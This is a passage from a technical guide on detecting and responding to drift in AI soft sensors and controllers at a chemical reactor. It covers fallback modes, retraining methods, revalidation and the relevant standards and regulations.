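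The margin trend reveals the problem early. If the weekly average varies randomly by about 0.1 °C, a steady fall of 0.1 °C a week is clear after three or four weeks. The margin reaches the plant's preset action level of 2.5 °C in week five, when the bed spends about an hour a week above its safe operating limit. Without this monitoring, the first sixteen weeks would look like a success worth about 900,000 euros.

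### Who should receive the signal

Operators should see the margin live, next to the temperature, because they can lower the target at once. The weekly trend should also go automatically to a process safety engineer whose pay and promotion do not depend on output. In the example, restoring the margin in week 16 costs 107,500 euros a week and reduces the risk of an accident that probably wouldn't have happened that year anyway, so a manager with a production target has a strong incentive to ask for another month of data.

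The Tosco refinery shows what can happen without such a route. Its emergency procedure required operators to release the reactor's pressure quickly if any temperature passed 800 °F (427 °C). In March 1996 one bed was above that limit for 13 minutes and reached 1,000 °F (538 °C). On 19 January 1997 a bed in the same reactor reached 998 °F (537 °C). Both times, operators regained control by other means without releasing the pressure. Two days after the second excursion, a pipe at another of the hydrocracker's reactors burst.

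Managers knew about the 19 January excursion but did not know at first how hot the bed had become, because nobody had written the peak temperature in the operators' or supervisors' logs. The area supervisor told investigators that, as far as he knew, no temperature had exceeded 800 °F in his time there. A Tier 3 count of excursions and demands, taken automatically from the instruments, would have included both events.

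Other warnings did reach management, but in reports about production. In July 1996 the refinery's technical staff reported that seven beds had temperature differences above the 45 °F (25 °C) limit then in force. EPA says they gave this as the reason operators could not reduce diesel production to its target. One operator described a strong expectation to "produce barrels", and EPA found no sign that staff had guidance for when safety and production goals conflicted. *Seven minutes to failure* (Abhari and Tomlinson, 2023) reports that releasing the pressure also stopped production, and that recovery took about two days. It identifies the root cause as a management culture that tolerated departures from the emergency procedure.

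The safety engineer should have to approve any reduction in the margin and any reset of the baseline that a monitor uses. The production team should still contribute to these decisions, because its members know the plant best and an outsider who insists on one unnecessary degree of margin costs the plant about 3.5 million euros a year. The team can supply evidence that a smaller margin is safe, such as a real reduction in the bed's temperature variation, and can increase the margin at any time without approval.

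## Responding when drift is found

A chart alarm or a shrinking margin shows that something has changed but seldom shows what. Finding the cause can take days, and until then the controller keeps acting on an estimate that may be wrong. Staff should therefore make the plant safe first, then diagnose the cause, repair it, revalidate whatever they changed, and return the controller to normal service.

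Suppose the chart that compares the reactor's first two thermocouples raises an alarm. The first now reads 0.6 °C lower relative to the second than it did when engineers trained the soft sensor. Either instrument may have drifted, or the temperature profile in the bed may have changed.

### Making the plant safe

Operators can act before anybody knows the cause. The soft sensor's local gains for the two thermocouples are 2.0 and −1.5. If the first reads 0.6 °C low, the estimate is 1.2 °C low, and if the second reads 0.6 °C high, the estimate is 0.9 °C low. Lowering the target from 177 to 175.8 °C covers both cases and costs about 11,500 euros a day. A changed profile could cause a larger error, and only a reference measurement can show how large, so staff should take one now instead of waiting for the next ten-weekly measurement.

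Plant staff should write down in advance the criteria for taking stronger action. These criteria are for the example reactor, and another plant would need its own numbers.

| Response | Criteria | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the back-off | Confirmed alarm with a plausible error of up to 1.5 °C, or reported margin below 2.5 °C | Lower the target by the plausible error, or by enough to restore the margin |
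| Advisory use | Plausible error above 1.5 °C, readings outside the tested range, or no diagnosis after a week | Hold the coolant set-point and let operators decide on each recommended change |
| Conventional control | Reported margin below 1 °C, estimate above 181 °C, estimate missing or stuck, no valid plan from the MPC three times running, or an error that nobody can bound | Switch to the coolant loop and its fallback set-point |
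| Less feed, or shutdown | Thermocouples still rising under conventional control, or a loss of cooling | Cut the feed, with the trip still active |

An uncorrected error of 1.5 °C would put the bed above its safe operating limit 6.7% of the time. The threshold for the estimate is 181 °C because ordinary variation occasionally takes even a properly working reactor above 180 °C, and operators would soon stop trusting a rule that was triggered each time.

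Advisory use, in which operators approve each move the model proposes, protects the plant only if they have evidence that doesn't come from the model. An operator who relies on the same biased estimate adds little but delay. Automated review is not necessarily better. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language models that proposed responses to 20 fault scenarios in a simulated reactor and distillation column. With the smallest model, 13 scenarios ended in a plant stop when nothing reviewed its proposals, and 15 did when the model judged its own proposals. Fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure reduced the number to 7.

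The table includes the last row because some faults leave no milder option. In four of the scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single supervisory action that would have returned the plant to normal operation.

Conventional control needs its own margin because it may hold the plant less tightly. *Real-time nonlinear model predictive control framework for event-triggered switching* (2026) compares an MPC program with an ordinary feedback controller on a batch polymerisation process. The feedback controller kept the pressure closer to target when there were no disturbances, but in the worst disturbance tested its largest pressure deviation was 3.44 MPa, against 1.24 MPa for the MPC program. If the standard deviation of the reactor's hot-spot temperature doubled to 2 °C under fallback control, a margin of three standard deviations would be 6 °C, and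 the bed would have to average 174 °C. By the simple heat balance used earlier, the coolant would then have to be at about 165.6 °C instead of 167 °C.

Any operator should be free to move down the table without asking. Moving back up should wait for revalidation, and this wait also keeps the plant from flipping between modes. Skogestad describes such chattering in switched feedback loops, where noisy measurements can cause it. A minimum time in each mode prevents it, but he considers that usually unnecessary if the idle controller tracks what the active one is doing.

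### Handing over without a jump in the valves

If the AI only writes a set-point, the coolant loop never stops running, and a gradual move to the fallback set-point is enough.

If the AI moves the valve itself, the incoming controller needs the right starting state. A feedback controller that uses the present and the accumulated error calculates

valve opening = K · error + accumulated term

Suppose the coolant valve is 70% open, the coolant is 0.5 °C warmer than its set-point, and K is 10% per degree. The present error contributes 5%, so the accumulated term must start at 65%. If it still held 50% from the last time the controller ran, the valve would jump to 55%, reducing cooling to the bed when the coolant is already too warm. The controller's software should therefore keep recalculating the accumulated term from the valve's actual position while the controller is idle.

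More complex controllers store several past readings and moves. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends loading that memory with the plant's actual readings and moves. If the controller accumulates error and the measurement is steady during loading, the controller's output then equals the opening already in use. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) runs both controllers in parallel and, at the switch, gives the incoming one the internal state that best reproduces the plant's latest input and output. Switching back to the AI requires the same care.

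### Faulty sensor or changed process

Engineers can start by asking whether one instrument disagrees with the rest or many have moved together. Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, turn this into a calculation. For each instrument, their program predicts the reading from other instruments only, and computes

score = |reading − prediction| / usual size of that gap

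The program weights each score by how reliable the prediction is, then subtracts the median score of the other instruments. If one thermocouple scores 6 and the others score about 1, the result is about 5, which suggests a faulty sensor. If a new feed pushes every score to about 6, the result is near zero and the program leaves the readings unchanged.

The method, which corrects suspect readings before prediction, was tested with eight kinds of prediction model on three processes. It cut the average error by 80% on data with injected faults and by 31% on ordinary test data. In detailed tests on simulated penicillin production, it improved predictions in 46 of 47 fault cases. The exception was a biased temperature reading, the fault of most interest at the reactor.

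Instruments can also agree because they share a fault. Two readings may pass through the same transmitter, or one may be calculated from the other. Before training, the method uses a language model to identify independent references from the plant's variable lists and process descriptions, so it can go wrong if those documents are as out of date as Texas City's calibration sheet.

A sensor that gives a lone odd reading may still be working. A thermocouple that reads high may be the only one near a new hot spot, so operators should treat its reading as correct until somebody has checked it.

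Mass and energy balances bring in instruments that the soft sensor may not use. Suppose the reactor's coolant flows at 50 kg/s, has a heat capacity of 2 kJ per kg per degree, and warms by 4 °C:

heat removed = 50 × 2 × 4 = 400 kW

The laboratory finds that 80% of the reactant has been converted. With 10 mol/s of reactant entering and 50 kJ released per mole,

heat released = 10 × 0.80 × 50 = 400 kW

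If these figures disagreed by much, a flow meter, a coolant thermometer or the product analysis would be wrong. The balance is coarse because it leaves out heat losses and the warming of the gas, and an error of 0.2 °C in the coolant's temperature rise shifts it by 5%. Agreement doesn't rule out a problem with the catalyst, because energy balances whatever the catalyst's condition. Engineers next calculate the conversion the original catalyst would give with today's coolant and feed. If that is 84%, the catalyst has probably lost activity.

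| Evidence | Drifting thermocouple | Catalyst ageing near the inlet |
|---|---|---|
| Other thermocouples | Consistent with each other | Deeper ones read higher than before |
| Heat balance | Closes | Closes |
| Conversion for the present coolant and feed | As expected | Usually lower than expected |
| Reference thermocouple in the same position | Disagrees with the installed one | Agrees with it |
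| Maintenance log | Recent work on the instrument, or an overdue calibration | Many months since the catalyst change |

With a good process model, software can separate the causes continuously. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) applies two observers (programs that infer unmeasured quantities from measured ones) to a model of a hazardous reactor. One tracks a slow drift in the analyser and the other tracks a coolant fault, and each is designed to disregard the fault that the other tracks. Both allow for uncertainty in the reaction rate.

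Dates are often the easiest evidence to get. If the CUSUM chart indicates that a shift began on the day of a recalibration, the recalibration is probably the cause. The log should include software work, since a changed unit conversion or a database that fills gaps with old values can look just like a change in the plant.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a wrong assumption about the cause of drift can distort an estimate of a model's accuracy. The researchers used a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service, and broke a database join so that half the customers appeared inactive. A standard method that assumes customers' behaviour has changed then estimated the model's accuracy score with an error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 when assuming no change. The paper proposes reproducing the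 suspected fault in old data with known answers. At the reactor, engineers could subtract 0.6 °C from the first thermocouple's past readings, rerun the soft sensor, and see how far its estimate falls.

In the running example, a reference thermocouple agrees with the first instrument, the second instrument passes its calibration check, the reading from a deeper thermocouple has risen, and conversion is four points low. These results show that the catalyst has aged. Compared with three reference measurements, the soft sensor reads 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 °C low, an average of 1.0 °C.

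### Choosing a repair

If an instrument is at fault, technicians should repair it and leave the model unchanged. Engineers should also mark the data from the faulty period so that nobody trains a model on it later. If the process has changed, engineers have four main options.

| Method | What changes | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias correction | One number added to the output | A few reference measurements | The error may vary with operating conditions |
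| Fine-tuning | Some or all parameters, starting from their present values | Days or weeks of data with true values | The model forgets older conditions |
| Full retraining | All parameters, starting afresh | Enough data to cover every condition | It is slow, and data from before the change may mislead |
| Online updating | Selected parameters, at each new true value | A steady supply of true values | The model learns sensor faults |

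For the reactor, a bias correction adds 1.0 °C to the estimate. The soft sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, so an average of three measurements has a standard error of about 0.4 °C. Covering that uncertainty at 95% confidence requires another 0.7 °C of back-off, which makes the target 176.3 °C until more measurements are available. If the error turned out to depend on feed rate, a constant correction would not fix it, and engineers would have to adjust the model.

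Fine-tuning and retraining depend heavily on how much data there is. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) points out that the smaller the data set, the more weight new data carry in retraining. Five new reference measurements make up about 2% of the data when added to 200 old ones, but 20% when added to 20, where one bad measurement could make the model much less accurate. Some changes also reverse. *When to Retrain* (2026) tests a recurring drift, in which the relation between inputs and output alternates between two states. If a plant alternates between two feedstocks in this way, keeping a model for each is better than retraining a single model at every switch.

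Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model*, used data from a 660 MW coal-fired power station to compare ways of fine-tuning a neural network that estimated the drop in flue-gas pressure across an air preheater. They trained the network on January data and counted it as failed when its average daily error exceeded twice its original test error three times in a row, which happened between 7 and 10 April. They then updated it with the batch of data in which it had failed and the batch before, and tested it on the rest of April.

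| Root-mean-square error | 5-day batches | 8-day batches |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, January | 0.0381 | 0.0385 |
| Last layer updated | 0.0400 | 0.0537 |
| All layers updated | 0.0674 | 0.0384 |
| Ensemble of updated models | 0.0564 | 0.0652 |

According to the paper's text, the ensemble was the most accurate method with 5-day batches, but in its figures, updating the last layer was more accurate. The figures fit a common pattern in which larger updates need more data. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one failure of one model. The data's averaging interval also changed from 10 minutes in January to 8 in April, which may have contributed to the failure. The model's most influential input stayed the same throughout, so a stable ranking of inputs doesn't show that a model is still valid.

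### Updating at every measurement

Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Staying Alive*, a study from the University of Texas at Austin and ExxonMobil, propose correcting a neural network a little whenever a new measurement arrives. They expected that a slow change in the plant would make only a few of the network's parameters wrong. Their method, the subset extended Kalman filter, adjusts those and leaves the others alone. A Kalman filter combines an existing estimate with new evidence according to how uncertain each is. Here the estimates are the network's own parameters, and a matrix P holds their uncertainty. Each new measurement sets off five steps:

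1. The network makes its prediction, and the program subtracts it from the measured value to get the error.
2. The program calculates H, the change in the prediction for a small change in each parameter.
3. It selects the parameters with the most effect on the loss, such as the top 1% or 5%. Alternatively, it selects every parameter whose effect exceeds a threshold set during training.
4. For those parameters only, it calculates a gain and applies the correction. With one output, K = P·H / (Hᵀ·P·H + R), and new parameters = old parameters + K · error. R represents measurement noise.
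5. It updates the uncertainty: new P = (I − K·Hᵀ)·P + Q. The small term Q stops P from shrinking to nothing, so the network can keep learning.

In a model with one adjustable parameter, an offset, H is 1. If P and R are both 0.25 and the prediction is 1.0 °C too low, K is 0.5 and the offset rises by 0.5 °C. P then falls to 0.125 plus Q, so the next error of the same size will move the offset less.

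Hammond and colleagues tested the filter only on simulated systems. In the simplest, which had one variable, fine-tuning and full retraining gave almost the same error, and the filter's error was about two-thirds lower. In a stirred-tank reactor, one reaction rate rose steadily by about 65% over 36 hours. The mean squared error was 0.736 for the untouched network, 0.029 after fine-tuning all the parameters and 0.012 with the filter. Selecting parameters by threshold was less accurate, and the stricter threshold gave 0.032, slightly worse than fine-tuning. Updating all parameters, the top 5% or the top 1% gave errors identical to five figures, so the selection probably had no effect in those runs.

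The largest test used a simulated catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. A network with 9,247 parameters predicted 31 plant variables up to 60 steps ahead. It was trained on nine days of normal operation and then tested on five changes, each in its own day of data. For fine-tuning, the table gives the version that adjusted all parameters, which had the lowest error in every case.

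| Change (mean squared error) | No update | Fine-tuning | Filter, all parameters | Filter, best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouled heat exchanger | 0.779 | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.173 |
| Less efficient condenser | 0.228 | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Drifting naphtha flow sensor | 0.200 | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Leaking air valve | 1.08 | 0.196 | 0.198 | 0.209 |
| Higher pressure drop | 58.4 | 0.300 | 0.445 | 0.342 |

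The filter did a few per cent better than fine-tuning on three of the changes and about as well on the valve leak. Fine-tuning did better on the pressure drop, where the plant changed drastically and then stayed at its new state, although its lead over the best subset is within the margin of error. This result is consistent with the theory behind the filter, which assumes slow drift in one direction. Choosing between the two methods matters much less than updating the model at all. The filter was also faster, taking less than 0.8 seconds per update on average, while fine-tuning all the parameters took 0.8 to 3.2 seconds. Both are fast enough for a plant that takes readings every minute.

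The study's most important warning is in the sensor-drift row, where the plant had not changed but the updated network learned to predict a drifting flow sensor's false readings. The score compares predictions with recorded values, so copying the fault counted as an improvement, from 0.200 to 0.165. A residual chart would also have stopped signaling the fault. Hammond and colleagues conclude that updating should run alongside fault detection and data validation. A program should check each measurement against independent instruments before the network learns from it, and stop learning when the check fails.

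The filter also needs a true value for every update, and the hot-spot estimate gets one only every ten weeks. Using the soft sensor's own output as the true value would only confirm its errors. Hammond and colleagues have not yet tested the filter in a control loop, where they say engineers would also have to consider stability.

### Using shift logs to correct a frozen model

ROAM, the adaptation system from Zong and colleagues, adds a correction to the soft sensor's output without changing the sensor's parameters. At the start of each operating period, and only then, a language model reads shift logs, maintenance records and some early process signals. For each of the five kinds of mismatch listed earlier, it gives a direction between −1 and 1, a strength and a confidence. The direction multiplied by the strength is the starting estimate for that mismatch, and low confidence makes the estimate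 more uncertain. A Kalman filter then revises the five estimates as laboratory results and process signals arrive.

Several limits restrain the correction. One multiplies it by

size of the estimate / (size of the estimate + its uncertainty)

so ROAM applies half the correction when the two are equal. Another reduces it when the plant is far from anything in the training data. With weak evidence, the output falls back to that of the original model.

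In tests based on a thickener at a plant in Nanjing, which removes water from mining waste, hidden changes such as altered slurry properties gave these errors for one type of network:

| Method | Mean absolute error, hidden changes |
|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.0230 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 0.0229 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 0.0226 |
| ROAM | 0.0183 |

ROAM cut the error by 20%, but nearly all of that gain came from laboratory results and process signals, which need no language model. With a neutral starting estimate in place of the language model's judgement, the error was 0.0185. ROAM's main safeguard is a gate that limits corrections in unfamiliar conditions. Without it, the error on hidden changes fell to 0.0053, but the system did worse than the frozen model on changes visible in the inputs.

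Zong and colleagues say that the safeguards don't guarantee an improvement, and with one type of network ROAM slightly increased the errors from faulty sensors. ROAM also works less well when several things change at once or when the logs are poor. It may be more dependable for diagnosis, where an engineer can check the language model's stated reason against the log entry.

### Automatic updating or locked models

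Engineers disagree about whether a model in service should update itself. The best evidence for frequent updating comes from real semiconductor production. Choi and colleagues trained models on the first quarter of each of two wafer data sets and tested them on the last 60%. On one data set, a frozen linear model had a root-mean-square error of 1.30. Refitting it regularly to recent wafers cut this to 0.73. Their system, which keeps its main model fixed and adds two small corrections after each wafer, reached 0.21. On the other data set, their system had an error of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for the best frozen model.

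Most of the improvement on the first data set came from one of the two corrections, a simple bias correction based on a running average of each machine's recent errors. Without it, the error went back up to 1.23. The test favours updating in one respect, because the true value arrived straight after each prediction, and few plants can get true values that quickly.

Delay also reduces safety. If the reactor's soft sensor drifts by 0.1 °C a week and approving a new version takes three months, the sensor's error grows by another 1.3 °C during the approval. Adding enough back-off to cover that increase costs 520 euros an hour.

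The argument for locking models is that an approval covers only one version. Zong and colleagues note that industrial plants freeze models after validation, and that changing the parameters invalidates the certification and may damage validated behaviour. A model that changes daily is never the version described in its test report. It may also have learned a sensor fault, as in the cracker test, or adapted to a slow change so that the charts don't show it. The same objections apply to retuning the controller automatically, as in the district heating study.

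When a limit protects people, it is better to lock the main model and allow a small automatic correction with fixed bounds. At the reactor, the bounds should depend on the correction's direction. A correction that raises the estimate makes the controller cool the bed, so the program can apply it at once, up to a total of 1.5 °C. One that lowers the estimate makes the controller warm the bed, so it should wait for approval. Reaching the bound should raise an alarm. Cooling isn't safer in every process, because cold conditions in a batch reactor can let unreacted feed build up and then react all at once. Continuous updating is easier to justify where an error would only reduce product quality.

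### Revalidation and return to service

Revalidation starts with replaying data from old and new conditions and scoring each separately. The new data should include periods that the engineers kept out of the update. Hammond and colleagues deliberately judged their networks only on current data, but old conditions matter because they return. When the reactor gets fresh catalyst, a soft sensor that is no longer accurate for fresh catalyst will immediately give wrong estimates. Engineers should also repeat the tests with disturbed inputs, since an update can change the model's local gains.

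Engineers can use the replay to check directly whether the margin will shrink. They run the old and new versions on the same month of data and compare their estimates in the hours when the bed was close to its limit. If the new version averages 0.5 °C lower, the controller will run the real bed 0.5 °C hotter at the same target, and the time above 180 °C will rise from about 12 to 54 hours a year. The new version may well be more accurate, but the bed will still be closer to its limit than before, so the process safety engineer has to approve the change or lower the target to compensate.

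Vyas and Mercangöz use a scale that makes such comparisons possible across several variables:

margin = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

Each variable's margin is 1 at its normal operating point and 0 at its limit, and the overall margin is the smallest of these. One of the checks rejects an action if a 30-minute simulation shows the margin falling more than 0.2 below what it would be with no action. For the hot spot, whose full margin is 3 °C, 0.2 is 0.6 °C. The same tolerance would be too loose for comparing each model version with the previous one, because five updates that each just passed could use up almost all of the 3 °C. Every version should be compared with the margin that the plant originally approved.

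The next step is shadow running, in which the new version receives live data and its output goes only to a log. It should last through at least one change of feed tank and several reference measurements. Eight measurements would estimate the average error to within about 0.5 °C, but at one every ten weeks they would take well over a year, so the plant needs to schedule extra ones. Shadow running can't show how the plant will respond once the new version controls the process, because the old controller is still setting the conditions. Engineers should therefore repeat the closed-loop simulation, then start live operation with a wider back-off and keep that back-off until the monitoring charts have a new reference period.

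Rollback means restoring the whole previous package, including the model, its input scaling, the controller's tuning and the alarm limits. Staff should practise it before they need it. If the process itself has changed, however, the previous model no longer fits it, so the safe fallback is conventional control.

The written record should let somebody who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. For the reactor it might read:

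| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Alarm on the difference between thermocouples 1 and 2 |
| Immediate action | Target lowered from 177 to 175.8 °C |
| Diagnosis | Catalyst ageing near the inlet; both thermocouples sound |
| Evidence | Conversion 80% against 84% expected; three reference measurements, soft sensor 1.0 °C low on average |
| Change | 1.0 °C added to the estimate; model parameters unchanged |
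| Tests | Replay on fresh and aged catalyst; shadow run through two changes of feed tank |
| Effect on margin | Bed runs 1.0 °C cooler at any given target |
| New target | 176.3 °C, for review after five more reference measurements |
| Fallback | Coolant loop at 165.6 °C, tested on the day of the change |
| Approval | Process safety engineer and production manager, with names and date |
| Expires | At the next catalyst change |

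## Judging whether the safeguards are adequate

An insurer or regulator usually sees a plant's record of a change only after the plant's own staff have signed it, and then has to decide whether the evidence justifies the authority the plant has given its AI. No law or standard yet defines how much drift is acceptable, so much of that decision depends on engineering judgement.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

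CISA wrote its guidance with other US agencies and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It covers AI in operational technology, the computers and instruments that run physical equipment. CISA says model drift comes from new data that the training data did not represent, and that changes to a production process can also affect a model.

The agencies want owners to define when to return to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety threshold. Where an AI updates control logic, owners should add points at which a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state. Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs with their times, and identify the AI separately from human users and other machines so that an investigator can see who or what changed a set-point.

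CISA's firmest warning is about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false information.

The guidance is voluntary and gives no numerical thresholds for drift. Its performance targets, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, come from a fictional business case for predicting generator failures. The guidance also says that international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than plants, and the standards it lists are about cyber security. An assessor can use it to check what a file should contain, but not to decide whether 2.5 °C is the right action level for the reactor's margin.

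CISA suggests that software safety thresholds can shift from set-points to anomaly detection as a plant's processes mature. But a learned threshold can classify a thin margin as normal, so the plant should also keep a fixed threshold, measured from the safe operating limit.

### What functional safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Engineers who follow them start from a hazard and decide how much each layer of protection must reduce the risk. They specify what each safety function must do, build it, and keep testing it for as long as the plant runs. The standards grade reliability in safety integrity levels. A level 1 function may fail once in every 10 to 100 times it is needed, and a level 2 function once in every 100 to 1,000.

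For a simple function, the average probability of failure is about

λ · T / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test and T is the time between tests. If the reactor's trip has one such failure in 50 years and technicians test it every year, the probability is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, as in the earlier accident calculation. If the optimiser raises demands from one in ten years to one a year, keeping the same accident rate requires a failure probability of 0.001. Technicians would then have to test the trip about every five weeks, or the plant would need duplicate sensors and valves.

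The optimiser needs a safety assessment even though the trip is separate from it. Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than about once in eleven years. They must also compare the demand rate they assumed with the rate they observe, but the observed rate takes a long time to become informative. One year without a demand is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three a year. Supporting a rate of one in ten years would take 30 years without a demand, so assessors also need margin indicators.

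These standards are a poor fit for a model inside the safety function. The formula works for valves because they stick at a fairly steady rate and a test shows whether one has stuck. A soft sensor's errors depend on the state of the plant, and because they come from its design and training, two identical copies make the same error. The standards control design faults through a precise specification, checks at each stage, and an impact analysis and new validation after every modification. A neural network learns its behaviour from data instead of following a written specification, and each retraining counts as a modification.

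Operating experience can't easily supply the missing evidence. Supporting a claim of no more than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without one. If a supplier retrains the model every month, each version runs for only about 730 hours. Even with no failures, that is only enough to rule out rates higher than about one every ten days. Locking the model lets the hours accumulate, but hours run with fresh catalyst are weak evidence of how the model will perform when the catalyst is old.

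The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above. A proposal for new work, published by the British standards body BSI, says existing general standards "do not comprehensively address" the requirements for safety-critical AI. The current international document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it describes methods and risk factors without setting requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The reactor uses the last arrangement, which is the easiest to assess.

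TR 5469's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), was still in draft in 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April. Part 1 will set the requirements. The German standards body DIN describes part 1 in its project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, as a companion to existing functional safety standards, so plants will still need IEC 61511.

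### When EU law treats a model as a safety component

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and whether plant software is high-risk usually depends on whether the AI is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed the definition of that term. An AI system is now a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation is excluded, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

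A model that can trip the reactor is a safety component because of its purpose. The soft sensor probably is too, since a low estimate overheats the bed, although the owner could argue that the separate trip removes the danger. The optimiser is harder to classify because its stated purpose is profit. If it uses up the safety margin while working as designed, it has not failed or malfunctioned, so the definition of a safety component may miss objective drift. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

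A safety component is high-risk in only two settings. The first is critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and the duties there start on 2 December 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The second is a product that already needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws, such as some pressure equipment, and those duties start on 2 August 2028. The same safety-related software could be high-risk on a district heating network but not at a chemical plant whose owner added it to an existing reactor.

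Systems already in service on those dates stay outside the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining counts as such a change. An owner who fears that it does may put off retraining, so assessors should ask why a plant is still using an outdated soft sensor. For high-risk systems that keep learning, the AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider defined and documented at the first one. This favours corrections with fixed bounds over open-ended learning.

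The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers equipment such as compressors and centrifuges, applies from 20 January 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, explains that in future this regulation alone will set the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. The European Commission must write those requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. The Seveso III Directive on major accidents already covers sites with large quantities of dangerous substances, whatever software controls them.

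### Positions of the UK and US safety bodies

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies existing law to AI. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 sets goals without prescribing methods, so it covers neural networks as well as conventional equipment such as valves. Employers must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. At the reactor, extra reference measurements probably cost less than the back-off they save, so the owner would struggle to argue that they were not reasonably practicable.

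The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) outlined its regulatory approach to AI in January, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). HSE has studied AI in process safety at major-hazard sites and plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27. Its 2025 survey found more than 250 current and potential uses of AI that could affect health and safety. Whittaker's *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors* lists control of equipment and process plant as one of four main areas.

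The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't issue regulations. It does not appear to have taken a public position on AI in plant control. Its *M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (2025) covers the agency's own use of AI. In February 2026 the Board reaffirmed its list of safety priorities and added only contractor safety (Messer, *Board Action Report*, 2026).

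The Board's May 2026 report on an explosion at a Givaudan plant, which killed two employees and seriously injured three other people, is relevant to AI-controlled reactors. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) attributes the explosion to pressure relief devices inadequately designed for the runaway reaction, and lists safe operating limits among the report's five safety issues. Even a relief device that is completely independent of the controller can fail to protect the plant if its designers expected a milder reaction.

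### What operators can realistically oversee

Whether a human can correct an AI's error depends on how quickly the process moves. Suppose a partial loss of cooling raises the reactor's hot spot by 0.5 °C a minute, and an alarm sounds when the soft sensor's estimate reaches 181 °C. The hot spot reaches the trip point of 185 °C eight minutes later. An operator might need one minute to notice the alarm, three to find the cause and one to act, and the extra cooling might take four more to reach the bed. That totals nine minutes, so the trip acts first. If the soft sensor reads 2 °C low, the alarm sounds when the hot spot is already at 183 °C, which leaves only four minutes, or less in a real runaway because the temperature rise would accelerate.

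An operator has plenty of time to respond to a soft sensor that drifts by 0.1 °C a week, but sees almost no sign of the drift. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with monitoring, which they do badly, and deprives them of the practice they need to take over.

Alarms help only if operators believe them. CISA asks owners to compare false positives with the base rate of real faults. Forty separate CUSUM charts, each sampled every eight hours, would give about 94 false alarms a year. If the reactor has two real drifts a year, only about one alarm in fifty would be real. A single combined chart with the false-alarm rate of one CUSUM would give two or three false alarms a year, so nearly half of its alarms would be real. Alarms come much faster in emergencies. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford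 Haven refinery, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to the Health and Safety Executive's investigation.

Requiring approval for every move also creates work. An AI that proposes a change every five minutes makes 144 proposals in a twelve-hour shift. If each takes two minutes to check properly, checking them all would take nearly five hours. An approval rate close to 100% could mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. The plant can find out which by mixing wrong proposals into a simulator exercise. Even if operators reject all of 30 wrong proposals, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%.

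Manual skill needs regular practice, which costs money. Running the reactor on its fallback control at 174 °C instead of 176.3 °C loses about 11,000 euros per twelve-hour shift, or about 88,000 euros a year if four crews each do this twice. There is little evidence on how much practice is enough. Through its ThinkSHARP project, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is studying how handing mental work to AI affects people's performance in major-hazard industries. HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers to take part in the project's survey in March.

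Human approval is therefore most useful for errors that develop over hours or days and that operators can check against independent evidence. Faster errors need automatic protection, while slower ones need charts and scheduled measurements.

### Judging the reactor's file

The reactor is running at 176.3 °C, with a 1.0 °C correction to its soft sensor. Suppose the owner asks an assessor to accept the optimiser running in closed loop, along with three additions from the supplier: automatic monthly retraining, the routine that reduces the back-off after each week without a trip, and a language-model adviser that can write set-points.

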